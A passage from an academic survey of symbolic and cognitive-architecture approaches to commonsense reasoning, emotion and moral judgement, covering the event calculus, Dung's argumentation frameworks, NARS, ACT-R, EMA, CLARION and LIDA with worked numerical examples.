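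### The assumption that nothing else happened

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but adding the put-down event removed one here. This happened because step 1 assumed that no other event ended Holding. The story leaves that open, since Jack's sister could have taken the remote from him in the hallway.

Shanahan fills the gap with circumscription, a technique that John McCarthy introduced in 1980. It restricts a predicate to the cases that the given facts force on it. Applied to Happens, it turns the list of events into a complete list:

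Happens(e, t) if and only if (e is the pick-up and t = 1) or (e is the walk and t = 3).

It does follow from this that nobody took the remote. When the programmer adds the put-down event, circumscription replaces the old statement, which has two events, with a new one that has three. Each derivation is ordinary deduction, but the second starts from different premises, not just more of them. This lets a strict logic support default (or defeasible) reasoning.

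Shanahan applies the same technique to the effects of events, so that an event changes only what its description implies. Otherwise a programmer would have to list everything that each event does not change. With 100 kinds of event and 100 fluents, that could mean nearly 10,000 statements, most of them as obvious as "walking does not change the colour of the carpet". McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified this difficulty, now known as the frame problem, in the late 1960s. Shanahan illustrates it with a story in which someone loads a gun, sneezes and then shoots. The victim should die, but this does not follow unless something rules out the possibility that the sneeze unloaded the gun.

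Assuming that as little as possible changes does not solve the frame problem. Shanahan shows why with an example from Ray Reiter. Someone throws a coin onto a chessboard, where it may land on a white square, a black square or across both. Touching both is a bigger change than touching one, so a program that minimises change would wrongly rule it out. Shanahan's method avoids this mistake because it minimises unreported events and unexplained effects rather than change itself.

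The same method can also represent ignorance. In another of Shanahan's examples, someone loads a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires. The spin releases the fluent "loaded" from inertia, so the program, correctly, can prove neither that the victim is alive nor that he is dead. But the program treats the spin differently from the sneeze only because a person described them differently.

Defaults can also concern the circumstances of an action. Erik Mueller's textbook *Commonsense Reasoning* gives the example of Kimberly turning on a fan, which will start turning unless it is unplugged. A programmer can write the rule with an exception and apply circumscription to the exceptions, so that the program treats the fan as plugged in unless it is given facts to the contrary.

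How safe such assumptions are depends on where the facts come from. A storyteller who mentions the pick-up and the walk would normally mention the put-down too, so its absence from the story is decent evidence that it did not happen. In a patient's file, however, "no record of an allergy" may mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked. Many logic programs use negation as failure, which counts a statement as false whenever the program cannot prove it. The AI textbook chapter *Planning with Individuals and Relations* uses this method in its version of the event calculus. It gives the same results as circumscription in the remote example but could kill a patient whose allergy was never recorded, and nothing in the logic distinguishes the two cases.

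### From a contradiction to anything

The event calculus handles missing facts best. It handles contradictory facts much less well, as another of Shanahan's examples shows. A programmer defines Fred as happy exactly when he is neither hungry nor cold. Fred starts off hungry but warm, someone feeds him at time 10, and the program correctly derives that he is happy at time 11. Then the programmer adds an event at time 12 that upsets Fred and ends his happiness. Fred is still neither hungry nor cold, so the definition implies that he is happy, which contradicts the effect of the new event.

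In classical logic, the contradiction about Fred lets the program prove any sentence. From "Fred is happy" it can derive "Fred is happy or Paris is in Brazil", since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. Because the program can also prove that Fred is not happy, it can then conclude that Paris is in Brazil. The same steps work for any other sentence, so the program can prove both that Anna should keep her promise and that she should not. Logicians call this explosion. As Priest, Tanaka and Weber (2026) point out in *Paraconsistent Logic*, most of the standard alternatives to classical logic are explosive too.

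Logicians have designed paraconsistent logics to prevent this. Many of these logics disallow the last step, from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, because "not P" no longer excludes P once a theory contains both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes an inconsistent theory, which may deserve repair or further study, from an absurd one. That distinction seems right for any large store of facts. But the program loses a useful step in ordinary reasoning, and it still can't determine whether Fred is happy.

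Explosion is mainly a problem for programs that search for classical proofs. A Soar agent with both statements about Fred in working memory would fire whatever rules matched them. Those rules presumably wouldn't concern unrelated topics such as Brazil, but they might still lead the agent to do two incompatible things for Fred.

### A promise of secrecy

A program needs a way to decide what to believe when reasons conflict. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a method that ignores the content of the arguments and considers only which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable relative to a set S if members of S attack every argument that attacks it. A set is admissible if its members do not attack one another and each is acceptable relative to the set.

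Suppose Anna has promised to keep a colleague's secret. Three arguments bear on what she should do:

- a: She should keep the secret, because she promised.
- b: Someone's life is at risk unless she tells. This attacks a.
- c: The report of the danger is unreliable. This attacks b.

The most cautious of Dung's answers, the grounded extension, comes from starting with the empty set and repeatedly collecting every argument that is acceptable relative to the current set. Writing F for that operation:

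F(∅) = {c}, because nothing attacks c.

F({c}) = {a, c}, because c attacks b, the only attacker of a.

F({a, c}) = {a, c}, so the process stops.

Anna should keep the secret. Then she learns that a second, independent witness has confirmed the report. This adds an argument d, which attacks c. Now F(∅) = {d}, and F({d}) = {b, d}, because d attacks c, the only attacker of b. Applying F again changes nothing, so the accepted set is {b, d}, and Anna should tell. Nobody had to delete a or c, so the same procedure would accept them again if someone discredited the second witness.

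Most of the moral judgment in this example was made in choosing which arguments attack which. Here b attacks a and a does not attack b, because whoever set up the example had already decided that a threat to life overrides a promise. If a also attacks b, the grounded extension is just {d}. Anna should then believe the witness, but the confirmed report no longer settles whether she should keep the secret. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are admissible sets not contained in any larger admissible set. There are two in this case, {a, d}, which supports keeping the secret, and {b, d}, which supports telling.

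Dung illustrates such a standoff with Richard Nixon, who was a Republican, so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker, so presumably a pacifist. The two arguments attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, and the grounded extension is empty. Twenty-five years later, a retrospective with the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a medical example in which guidelines recommend one drug, a recent trial favours a newer one, and experts disagree about whether the trial had enough evidence. Two preferred extensions support the guideline drug and one supports the newer drug, and the grounded extension is again empty. Researchers have since added preferences, weights and probabilities to the framework, which can break such ties if someone can justify the numbers.

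Dung sums up the principle as whoever has the last word wins. In his opening example, two people from countries at war each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise their own. One of them then calls the other's government terrorist, which would excuse his own government's refusal to recognise it. If the exchange ends there, he wins whether or not the charge is true, because the method accepts any argument that nothing attacks. In Anna's case, d wins for the same reason.

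The framework is nonetheless general. Dung proved that several earlier systems for default reasoning, including Raymond Reiter's default logic, are special cases of it that differ only in how they construct arguments.

### Evidence that disagrees

Dung's basic framework has no quantities, so ten witnesses count for no more than one. Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, around amounts of evidence. He assumed that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing time, and so has to judge each statement by the evidence it has collected.

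In Temple University's *Evidence and Uncertainty*, w+ is the amount of evidence for a statement and w is the total amount, for and against. NARS attaches two numbers to the statement:

f = w+/w (frequency)

c = w/(w + k) (confidence)

The constant k, usually 1, sets how much future evidence to allow for. A coin that lands heads once in 2 tosses and one that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 both have a frequency of 0.5, but their confidences are 0.67 and 0.999. One more toss could change the first estimate a lot but would hardly affect the second.

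Suppose one neighbour has found the morning bus on time on 9 days out of 10, and another on 1 day out of 5. The first report has f = 0.9 and c = 10/11 = 0.91, and the second has f = 0.2 and c = 5/6 = 0.83. To combine them, NARS adds up the evidence, which gives 10 days out of 15:

f = 10/15 = 0.67

c = 15/16 = 0.94

The conflict does not let NARS derive arbitrary conclusions, and the larger sample has more influence. NARS pools two bodies of evidence only when they do not overlap, so it tracks the inputs behind each belief. This prevents it from counting a rumour twice when it arrives by two routes.

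Confidence went up even though the neighbours disagree sharply. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* explains that high confidence in NARS means new evidence will shift the estimate less, not that the estimate is closer to the truth. The pair (0.67, 0.94) would be the same if a single neighbour had counted 10 punctual days out of 15. Yet if those 10 days had fallen at random among the 15, the first neighbour would have seen nine or more of them less than 2 per cent of the time. A sensible person who saw the separate counts would ask whether the neighbours take the same bus, but the pooled pair no longer shows that they disagreed.

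NARS can also spread the effects of a contradiction through a chain of beliefs. Temple University's *Inference Rules* shows a run with abstract letters, which one can read as penguins, birds and flying things:

| Belief | Before (f, c) | After (f, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.86, 0.64 |
| Birds fly | 1.00, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.48 |
| Penguins fly | 0.00, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.81 |

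The first two beliefs imply that penguins fly, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. Solving the confidence formula for w, with k = 1, gives w = c/(1 − c), so this conclusion adds 0.22 units of evidence that penguins fly, against 4 units that they don't. Pooling them gives a frequency of 0.22/4.22, or 0.05. NARS also reasons backwards from the belief that penguins don't fly to the two premises, which most weakens "birds fly", the belief with the least support.

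That is a reasonable way to distribute doubt among three uncertain claims, but people keep both general beliefs and treat penguins as an exception, as a programmer would with a default rule. NARS would revise "penguins are birds" less if it started with more evidence for that claim, so the result depends heavily on the initial numbers.

The choice between two options can also depend on k. *Inference Rules* considers when a perfect record of n successes out of n should be preferred to 19 out of 20. NARS chooses the option with the higher expectation, c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5, which is closer to one half when there is little evidence. A perfect record needs at least seven successes to win if k = 1, and ten if k = 2. Neither threshold is obviously correct. *PLN and NARS* (2024) compares Wang's formulas with those of Probabilistic Logic Networks, a rival system that draws more directly on probability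 theory. When the background probabilities are very uncertain, the two systems often give nearly the same product of strength and confidence, though not the same strength or confidence separately. When those probabilities are better known, their conclusions from induction and abduction are quite different.

### Remembering from part of a cue

ACT-R meets incomplete information mostly as a problem of memory. It has to retrieve something useful from a description that may lack details or get some of them wrong. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the equations for a stored item's activation. The base level is

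B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + … + tₙ^−0.5),

where each t is the time since one use. Suppose Anna last used the memory "the remote is in the kitchen" 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The terms are 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, which add up to 0.8, and B = ln 0.8 = −0.22. The negative sign has no special meaning, since what matters is how the item compares with its rivals and with a minimum for retrieval. If Anna doesn't think of the remote for another minute, the sum falls to about 0.31 and the activation to −1.16.

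The current context adds to a memory's base-level activation. If an item is four times as likely to be needed when the kitchen comes up as it is in general, its association strength with the kitchen is ln 4, or 1.39. ACT-R splits a total weight of 1 equally among the elements of the current goal, so with two elements, the kitchen has a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.69. This raises the activation of the memory of the remote from −0.22 to 0.47.

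A cue can leave details out. If Anna tries to recall something and specifies only that it is in the kitchen, every item with that location is a candidate, and ACT-R retrieves the most active one. Partial matching handles cues with wrong details by subtracting a penalty for each mismatch instead of excluding the item. *Goals and Scope*, part of the documentation for the ACT-R software package ACTRModels.jl, gives an example with two animals in memory, a dog named Sigma and a rat named Bonkers. Both start with a base value of 1.5, and the mismatch penalty is 1. A request for a rat leaves Bonkers at 1.5 and lowers Sigma to 0.5. ACT-R then adds random noise, so it occasionally retrieves Sigma instead, but at the example's noise setting the usual formula gives Bonkers about a 97 per cent chance of retrieval.

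Partial matching can also cause systematic errors. Suppose Anna has a more active memory, at 0.9, that her phone is in the lounge. If she tries to recall where the remote is, with no help from context, the phone memory loses 1 point for the mismatch and ends up at −0.1. That is still higher than −0.22, so before noise is added, ACT-R retrieves the phone memory and gives the lounge as the answer. People make this kind of mistake too, which supports ACT-R as a psychological model, but it is a drawback in a system that gives advice.

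Activation measures how likely a memory is to be useful, not whether it is true. If Anna has stored both "the remote is in the kitchen" and "the remote is in the lounge", ACT-R will tend to retrieve the one she has used more recently or more often. Recent memories are usually more accurate for objects that move around, but frequent repetition is a poor guide to whether a rumour about a colleague is true, so a programmer would need to write production rules that check where a memory came from.

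ACT-R's equations are less settled than they look. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, says that important definitions, including the rate of decay, change from source to source without explanation. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter compared an ACT-R model with people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 subtasks. Without decay, the model's learning curve fitted the human data well over the first four trials, but the researchers had to modify the retention equation to match people's forgetting.

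### What somebody has to supply

People supplied the starting assumptions for all of these systems. They wrote the rule that picking up a remote releases its location, decided that danger to life attacks a promise, counted the punctual buses, chose k, and set the mismatch penalty. The conclusions follow from these choices, and anyone can check that they do. Any error in the choices carries into the conclusions, but a reader can find it by inspecting the choices.

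Writing down the necessary knowledge is feasible for a limited domain. People can tell that a marble in a closed jar will stay there while someone carries the jar across a room, without knowing the jar's exact shape or path. Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue built a knowledge base by hand for this sort of inference in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*. Containers turn up everywhere, but they are only one small part of everyday life.

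Speed is another difficulty. *Commonsense Reasoning with the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner* describes a program that translates a story into a large logic problem made of true-or-false statements and passes it to a general solver. A story with 50 fluents and 20 time points needs 1,000 such statements for the fluents alone. Solvers are often fast on problems of this size, but they aren't guaranteed to be. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2022) presents a method that works backwards from the question instead, after earlier attempts to automate the event calculus had run into difficulties.

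The problem is worse for robots. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) reviews work in which logical descriptions of actions raised concerns about heavy or unpredictable computation. The number of basic statements grows so quickly that programmers have to keep the description abstract, but the robot needs fine detail to move its arm. KnowRob, one of the systems it reviews, leaves the detail in the robot's ordinary control software and computes symbols from it only when a question requires them.

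These demonstrations also support cognitive architectures less directly than they support explicit rules. ACT-R is an architecture, and activation is part of its design. The philosopher John Pollock built OSCAR, an agent that reasons with defeasible arguments. But a programmer can run the event calculus or Dung's method without building an architecture, and the event calculus is seldom part of one.

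One likely reason is that an agent such as Soar needs no axioms for inertia, because the changes its operators make stay in working memory until something undoes them. This works less well when the agent learns about an event late. If it is told that Jack put the remote down before leaving the lounge, but only after he has reached the kitchen, it needs further rules to review past events and correct its description of the present. In the event calculus, the programmer adds the same single line whether the information arrives early or late.

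## Working models of emotion, empathy and well-being

A logic can establish that nobody has moved the remote, but to model emotion, a program also has to work out what that fact means for somebody's goals. The usual method is appraisal, which evaluates an event against an agent's goals. According to the psychological theory behind it, a letter from an employer frightens Anna because she judges that it threatens something she wants, that the threat may come true, and that she can do little about it.

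The theory suits architectures because many of them already hold explicit goals, plans and beliefs that a program can inspect. *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems* treats the theory as a design specification of the judgements a system must be able to make to respond sensibly to events.

### How EMA derives an emotion

Marsella and Gratch (2009) built the program EMA, short for "emotion and adaptation", on Soar. Its working memory holds past events, the present state of the world and plans for the future. Actions have conditions, effects and probabilities. Each state has a utility, a number that is positive if the state is desirable for the agent and negative if it is undesirable.

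EMA checks every statement in this record that bears on someone's goals. It works out how desirable and how likely the state is, whether any known action could have predicted it, who caused it, and how far the agent or anyone else could change it. Simple rules turn the answers into emotions:

| Appraisal | Emotion |
|---|---|
| No known action could have predicted it | Surprise |
| Desirable but not certain | Hope |
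| Desirable and certain | Joy |
| Undesirable but not certain | Fear |
| Undesirable and certain | Sadness |
| Undesirable, caused by someone else, and at least partly controllable | Anger |
| Undesirable for someone else, and caused by the agent | Guilt |

The intensity of a fear depends on the likelihood of the threat times the utility at stake. Suppose Anna's employer may close her office. She gives that outcome a utility of −80 and a probability of 0.25:

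fear = 80 × 0.25 = 20

Then a colleague shows her a memo that raises the probability to 0.75:

fear = 80 × 0.75 = 60

If the office does close, the outcome is certain, and the rules now give sadness. If Anna also blames her manager and thinks she could still get the decision reversed, the rules give anger as well.

EMA then selects a way to cope, usually one that changes whatever produced the emotion. If Anna has some control, EMA gives priority to a plan, such as applying to another branch or asking someone senior to step in. If she has little control but the situation may change without her, it gives priority to waiting. Otherwise it changes her beliefs or desires, which reduces her fear without making the office any less likely to close. Wishful thinking lowers the probability she gives to the closure. If that falls from 0.75 to 0.5, her fear falls from 60 to 40. Distancing lowers the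 value she puts on what she stands to lose. If the job matters only half as much to her, her fear falls from 60 to 30.

Marsella and Gratch set out to model human emotion, and a faithful model reproduces human faults, including wishful thinking. But an adviser should recognise wishful thinking in others without engaging in it.

### A pigeon in the laboratory

Marsella and Gratch were filming actors when a pigeon flew in through the window, and the incident became their main example. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor seemed to go from surprise to fear, raised her umbrella as if to hit the bird, then relaxed, smiled and showed concern for it. Some psychologists explain such sequences with separate fast and slow kinds of appraisal. Marsella and Gratch propose a single kind that is always fast, and attribute the delays to other processes, such as noticing the bird, working out what it might do, and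 moving.

In EMA's version, an unexpected sound causes surprise, so the agent looks round and sees a bird approaching. It infers that the bird may attack. The bird is too close to hit, so the agent has little control over the threat. This produces fear, and the agent backs away. It now has room to swing the umbrella, which gives it more control, so its fear changes to anger and it plans to strike. Then the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair, and the probability of an attack drops to zero. The agent goes to help because its designers gave it a preference for the bird to be unharmed.

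The sequence fits the video quite well, but Marsella and Gratch had watched the video before they wrote the model. EMA could not infer another agent's intentions, so they added a special rule for guessing that the bird might attack. They also set each action's duration in milliseconds by hand, which they acknowledge gives them a lot of room to fit the data. Even so, EMA predicted anger at the end, because the bird's injury was undesirable, the agent had not caused it, and the agent could do something about it. The actor instead appeared to feel something closer to empathy.

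### Comparing EMA with people's answers

In *Evaluating a General Model of Emotional Appraisal and Coping*, Gratch and Marsella (2004) tested their model, EMA, on two scenarios that someone else had written. The scenarios came from a clinical questionnaire in which people imagine a stressful situation as it develops, and their answers are compared with a profile of how healthy adults respond. One scenario involved a loss that might happen, and the other a loss that the person might reverse. For the first, they set the utility at 100 and raised the probability from 50 to 75 per cent, then set it to either 100 or 0.

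EMA fully reproduced seven of the nine trends Gratch and Marsella checked and partly reproduced the other two. It produced more sadness over the reversible loss than over the threatened one, which is the opposite of the pattern in the profile. The score is somewhat too favorable to EMA, because the wording of the scenarios guaranteed one of the seven trends and Gratch and Marsella had considerable freedom in turning the others into numbers. They also compared EMA with the typical adult, who may not closely resemble any actual person.

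Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, compared EMA's equations with rivals using data from 101 people who played the board game Battleship for money. Each opponent secretly worked for the experimenters and used a hidden camera to control the hits and misses. Players rated their emotions and their chances of winning at the start, middle and end of the game. The researchers then divided the players into four groups by how much they wanted to win, and fitted several published types of equation to the group averages.

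EMA calculates hope and fear by multiplying utility by probability. This formula fit the players' ratings with an r² of 0.93 for hope and 0.92 for fear, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Adding utility and probability instead gave 0.60 and 0.30. Sadness grew with roughly the cube of the chance of losing, so at even odds it would have reached only about an eighth of its full strength, ignoring a small constant. In EMA, sadness arises only when a loss is certain. The players' ratings fell between that pattern and a steady rise with the chance of losing.

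This is good evidence for multiplication as an account of hope and fear in a drawn-out contest, but weaker evidence for EMA as a whole. The experiment left out most of the other appraisals, and several numbers could be adjusted in each fit to match averages. The players may also have reported what they thought they ought to feel, and the researchers included EMA's creators, who had a stake in the result.

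Gratch and Marsella also ran a pilot with 19 volunteers, who watched virtual soldiers react to a disagreement between a sergeant and a lieutenant. When the soldiers nodded along with the sergeant, 78 per cent of the volunteers agreed with him, compared with 33 per cent when the soldiers sided with the lieutenant. The experimenters had edited the soldiers' reactions by hand, so the pilot tested whether emotional displays influence people, not whether EMA chooses the right ones.

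### Emotion in Soar's own cycle

Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, ask why a thinking system would need appraisals. They start from the work of Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, who described the steps behind any immediate response, including perceiving a stimulus, attending to it, comprehending it and forming an intention. Each step needs information that appraisal theories also call for. For example, an agent has to judge what is relevant to its goals before it can decide what to attend to.

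Marinier and colleagues give the example of a person who must press a button to turn off a light whenever it comes on. She expects this to work, and for several trials it does. Then the experimenter secretly disconnects the button. She presses it, the light stays on, and she compares this with her prediction and finds a mismatch. She is surprised because she was almost certain of the outcome. If she thinks she broke the button, she may feel shame, and if she thinks the experimenter is thwarting her, she may feel anger. In Soar, rules and operators carry out these steps and produce the appraisals along the way. Marinier and colleagues took their list of sixteen appraisals from the psychologist Klaus Scherer, partly because most other theories have only six to eight.

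Soar distinguishes between emotion, mood and feeling. According to the summary in *EDA, An Empathy-Driven Computational Architecture* (Yu, Morri and Eliott, 2021), an emotion is the current set of appraisal values, a mood is a fading average of recent emotions, and a feeling combines the two. The agent can perceive only the feeling, so a run of failures can affect its reaction to a minor setback.

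According to Gratch and colleagues, Marinier's intensity formula multiplies the stakes by

OP × DE + (1 − OP)(1 − DE),

where OP is the probability the agent gave to the outcome and DE is how far events departed from that expectation. The first time the button fails, both are close to 1, and so is the result. If she had expected the light to go off only half the time, the result would be 0.5. If the button works exactly as she expects, it is zero. That is sensible for buttons, but it also means that a loss somebody fully expected causes no emotion when it arrives, which is hard to square with grief.

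Marinier and colleagues evaluated their model by checking whether its behaviour was qualitatively consistent with the two theories it combined. They thought they could not compare it directly with alternatives because nobody else had built such a combination. In the Battleship experiment, equations based on changes in expectation did worse than always guessing the average. Gratch and colleagues note that such equations do well for single gambles, where the result arrives all at once. In a long game, it is unclear which earlier moment the change should be measured from.

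Marinier's thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* (2008), uses emotion as an internal reward for reinforcement learning. An agent in a maze might otherwise get a reward only at the exit, after hundreds of moves. If it appraises each move as progress or a setback, it can learn from every move. This should speed up learning when the appraisals are accurate, but an agent with inaccurate appraisals may learn to favor a dead end that points towards the exit. To show that emotion caused any gain, an experimenter would need to compare the agent with one that gets an ordinary reward for progress at every step.

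### Sloman's layers and CLARION's drives

In Sloman's scheme, which Bickley and Torgler borrow, the reactive layer responds without considering alternatives, while the deliberative layer imagines what might happen and compares options. The third, reflective layer monitors the other two and tries to redirect them. Anna needs the deliberative layer to worry about the office closing. She may then try to stop thinking about the closure during a meeting and repeatedly fail. Sloman thinks this partial loss of control over one's thoughts is typical of grief and infatuation. It requires a reflective layer, because a system without one would not have that control in the first place.

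EMA can switch attention to its strongest appraisal and can choose to stop monitoring a threat, but its rules leave out the struggle between the two, which Sloman's scheme explains. The drawback, as Marsella and Gratch point out, is that a theory with several interacting processes is difficult to refute, because its defenders can adjust the interactions to fit almost any sequence of emotions. They admit that this applies to their own model too.

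Sloman's collaborator Matthias Scheutz tested a simpler idea by giving artificial agents an emotion process. Gratch and Marsella report that the agents made more adaptive decisions in a foraging task when they had this process. This is evidence that an emotion process can be useful, but a foraging agent can benefit from one without having all three of Sloman's layers.

CLARION, the architecture with explicit rules and implicit tendencies, starts from drives. Some are bodily, such as hunger and avoiding danger, and others are social, such as belonging and fairness. Drives compete to set the explicit goals that guide what the agent does. A drive is stronger when the need is greater and when the situation offers a way to meet it. In a simple version, its strength is the need multiplied by the opportunity. If Anna's need for company is 0.8 and her opportunity to satisfy it is 0.5, the strength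 is 0.4. A less urgent need of 0.6 with an opportunity of 0.9 has a strength of 0.54, so that drive would win over her need for company.

*Issues of Emotion* presents emotion in CLARION as the joint outcome of motives, appraisals, bodily reactions, readiness to act, and the monitoring of one's own thinking, rather than as a separate part of the design. This may well be closer to how people work, but it makes the model harder to test. An experimenter can remove EMA's appraisal rules and measure the difference, whereas removing emotion from CLARION would mean removing parts that also have other functions.

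### Empathy as appraisal for someone else

EMA can run the same appraisal from another agent's point of view. Suppose Anna's colleague Ben is close to retirement and gives the closure of the office a utility of only −40. He also has not seen the memo, so he still puts the probability at 0.25. From his perspective,

fear = 40 × 0.25 = 10.

Anna's fear is 60, and she would misjudge Ben badly if she assumed that he felt the same. To estimate his fear correctly, she has to work from his goals and beliefs. This is cognitive empathy, and it requires almost nothing beyond the mechanisms that produce her own emotions.

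The hard part is finding the −40 and the 0.25. A model's designer can type them in, but in a real office Anna would have to infer them from what Ben says, how he looks and what she knows about him. The calculation also doesn't make her share his fear or want to help him, and a swindler could use it to choose which colleague to frighten.

Designers can make the agent care about others by giving it preferences about others' states. In the pigeon example, the agent assigns negative utility to an injured bird. EMA also uses another agent's perspective to derive guilt, which can lead the guilty agent to make amends. Marsella and Gratch suggest adding rules for emotions such as fear on someone else's behalf, but note that the agent might need to block these emotions while the other party is a threat. If so, the actor could feel such emotions for the pigeon only after it had stopped flying at her.

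The Empathy-Driven Computational Architecture (EDA) would give empathy a larger role. In Yu and colleagues' design, empathy helps an agent weigh conflicting goals and cooperate with agents whose actions it cannot observe. In their example, two left-handed people share an office with one left-handed desk and take turns using it. One notices that the other is having a hard day and gives up her turn. In 2021 EDA was still a draft, and Yu and colleagues had not yet designed its modules for empathy and moral reasoning.

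EDA's predecessor, MultiA, did have an empathy module. A MultiA agent estimates another agent's situation, projects its own emotions onto it, and calculates a coefficient to weigh its goals. Projecting one's own emotions in this way is the shortcut that would mislead Anna about Ben. The coefficient is also higher for agents who have brought rewards in the past. This may help regular partners cooperate, but it is a poor basis for ethics, since a stranger in trouble has usually done nothing for the agent yet.

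In 2021, Yu and colleagues tested the draft's six basic emotions. They placed 225 simulated agents on a 15-by-15 grid to play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent in the centre began as a defector and the rest as cooperators. An agent with four neighbours earned 0.25 from each cooperating neighbour if it cooperated and 0.5 if it defected, and it dropped out if its total fell below a threshold. In 20 simulations with a threshold of 0.5, defection spread until every agent had dropped out. In another 20 with a threshold of 0.75, the defectors died out quickly and about 70 per cent of the cooperators survived.

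The emotions responded to these events but did not cause them. Agents changed strategy by imitating more successful neighbours, so empathy did not produce the cooperation at the higher threshold. Anger and sadness followed almost the same course, as did disgust and surprise. Yu and colleagues attribute the similarity between anger and sadness partly to the settings used. The experiment was a reasonable check on how the six emotions were calculated, but it provides no evidence that empathy improves an agent's decisions.

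### Well-being as a number

Little has been written about well-being in cognitive architectures, and the term usually refers to the agent's own internal state. ALEC, a robot-control architecture that inspired MultiA, tries to keep certain variables near a set point. A robot whose battery should stay about 80 per cent full would record lower well-being at 30 per cent than at 70. ALEC learns which behaviour leads to high long-term well-being in each situation. MultiA calculates well-being from its feelings and uses the result to train one small neural network for each available action. Both architectures learn from experience, so they can't be cleanly separated from machine learning.

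An agent can take other people's well-being into account in its rule for choosing between actions. A simple rule adds the agent's own benefit to the other person's benefit multiplied by a weight w. Suppose the left-handed desk is worth 10 to its owner for the day and 25 to her exhausted colleague. The total is 10 if she keeps it and 25w if she gives it up. She therefore offers him the desk at w = 0.5, when giving it up totals 12.5, but keeps it at w = 0.3, when giving it up totals 7.5. The rule is easy to inspect, but it leaves open the ethical questions of how to choose w and how to compare one person's benefit with another's.

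Neither method captures much of what makes a human life go well. A person may be fed, rested and safe, and still be lonely or stuck in work she finds pointless. Designers could add variables for friendship or purpose, but they would then have to decide the right level of each and how to trade one off against another. Bickley and Torgler's claim that architectures can help us understand well-being therefore has much less support than their claim about emotion.

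### Working models and trained ones

EMA and the Soar model go further than a verbal theory by showing that a program can derive emotions from explicit goals and beliefs, and that those emotions can change what it does next. To build EMA, Marsella and Gratch had to specify exactly how fear differs from anger. Running it exposed a mistake about the pigeon that a looser description might have hidden.

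These studies do not show that the models handle emotion better than a trained model would. The Battleship experiment compared equations with other equations, the questionnaire compared EMA with a profile of typical adults, and Yu and colleagues compared their simulated agents only with each other. Researchers have since scored language models on written tests of emotion, but those tests present stories in words, which someone would have to translate into actions, utilities and probabilities before EMA could use them. Much of the understanding may lie in that translation. A fair comparison would give both systems the same raw story and count the work needed to prepare it.

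Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 studies in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* and report difficulties with both approaches. Computing appraisals and scaling up cognitive models remain open problems, while systems built on language models sometimes misread context and reason poorly about emotions. Only a quarter of the studies dealt mainly with how emotions arise and affect thinking. Most of the others concerned recognising or expressing emotions, which a system can do without a model of why someone is upset.

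Like other explicit systems, EMA still has the advantage that anyone can trace its results. If Anna's fear rises from 20 to 60, the record shows that the probability changed while the utility stayed the same.

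## Working models of moral judgement

EMA can predict that closing an office would frighten Ben, but it can't judge whether closing it would be wrong. Researchers in machine ethics try to build programs that judge right and wrong, but they disagree about what to base them on. LIDA is modelled on how people make decisions in general, and MoralDM on the answers they give to moral dilemmas. Other researchers start from a principle in moral philosophy and use a theorem prover to check actions against it.

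### An argument inside LIDA

LIDA, the architecture in which coalitions of small processes compete for attention, has no separate component for moral decisions. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen argue that it doesn't need one, because the processes it uses for everyday decisions can also make many moral ones. Their main example is someone who wants to copy the office's Photoshop onto a home computer.

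A LIDA cycle runs as follows:

1. Perception. Detectors pick out simple features, from which LIDA recognises objects, situations and feelings. Every feeling has a fixed sign, positive or negative, and a strength that varies. These call up related memories, and small programs called codelets assemble everything into a model of the current situation.
2. Competition. Other codelets each push part of that model forward. The strongest coalition wins, and feelings add to its strength.
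3. Broadcast. The winning content goes to every module, above all to a store of action templates. Each template has a context, an action and an expected result.
4. Action. Templates whose contexts fit the broadcast become candidates, and LIDA carries out one of them.

A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, and because cycles overlap, there are five to ten per second. Wallach and colleagues think people make most moral choices in a single cycle. Deliberation starts when a situation seems new, and it takes many cycles.

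LIDA's design for deliberation comes from the psychologist William James. A codelet called a proposer wins the competition with the idea of copying Photoshop. This starts a timer and puts the proposal in the workspace, where the association between copying and stealing calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector then wins with "that would be stealing", which stops the timer. A supporter may restart the timer with the argument that the copy would mostly serve the company. If the timer runs out before another objection wins, LIDA will normally copy the software.

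The design includes three ways to stop the argument from going on forever. A monitoring process can end the deliberation once it has lasted long enough and select an option, although Wallach and colleagues had not yet implemented this. Each idea also loses strength every time it wins attention, and the timer gets a little shorter with each restart. If the timer starts at 20 cycles and loses two at every restart, then after five restarts an objection has only ten cycles, or one to two seconds, to win attention.

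This is a believable account of how people talk themselves into things, but it doesn't ensure that the better argument wins, since a strong temptation can outlast a sound objection. Wallach and colleagues accept this and describe the model as "morally neutral".

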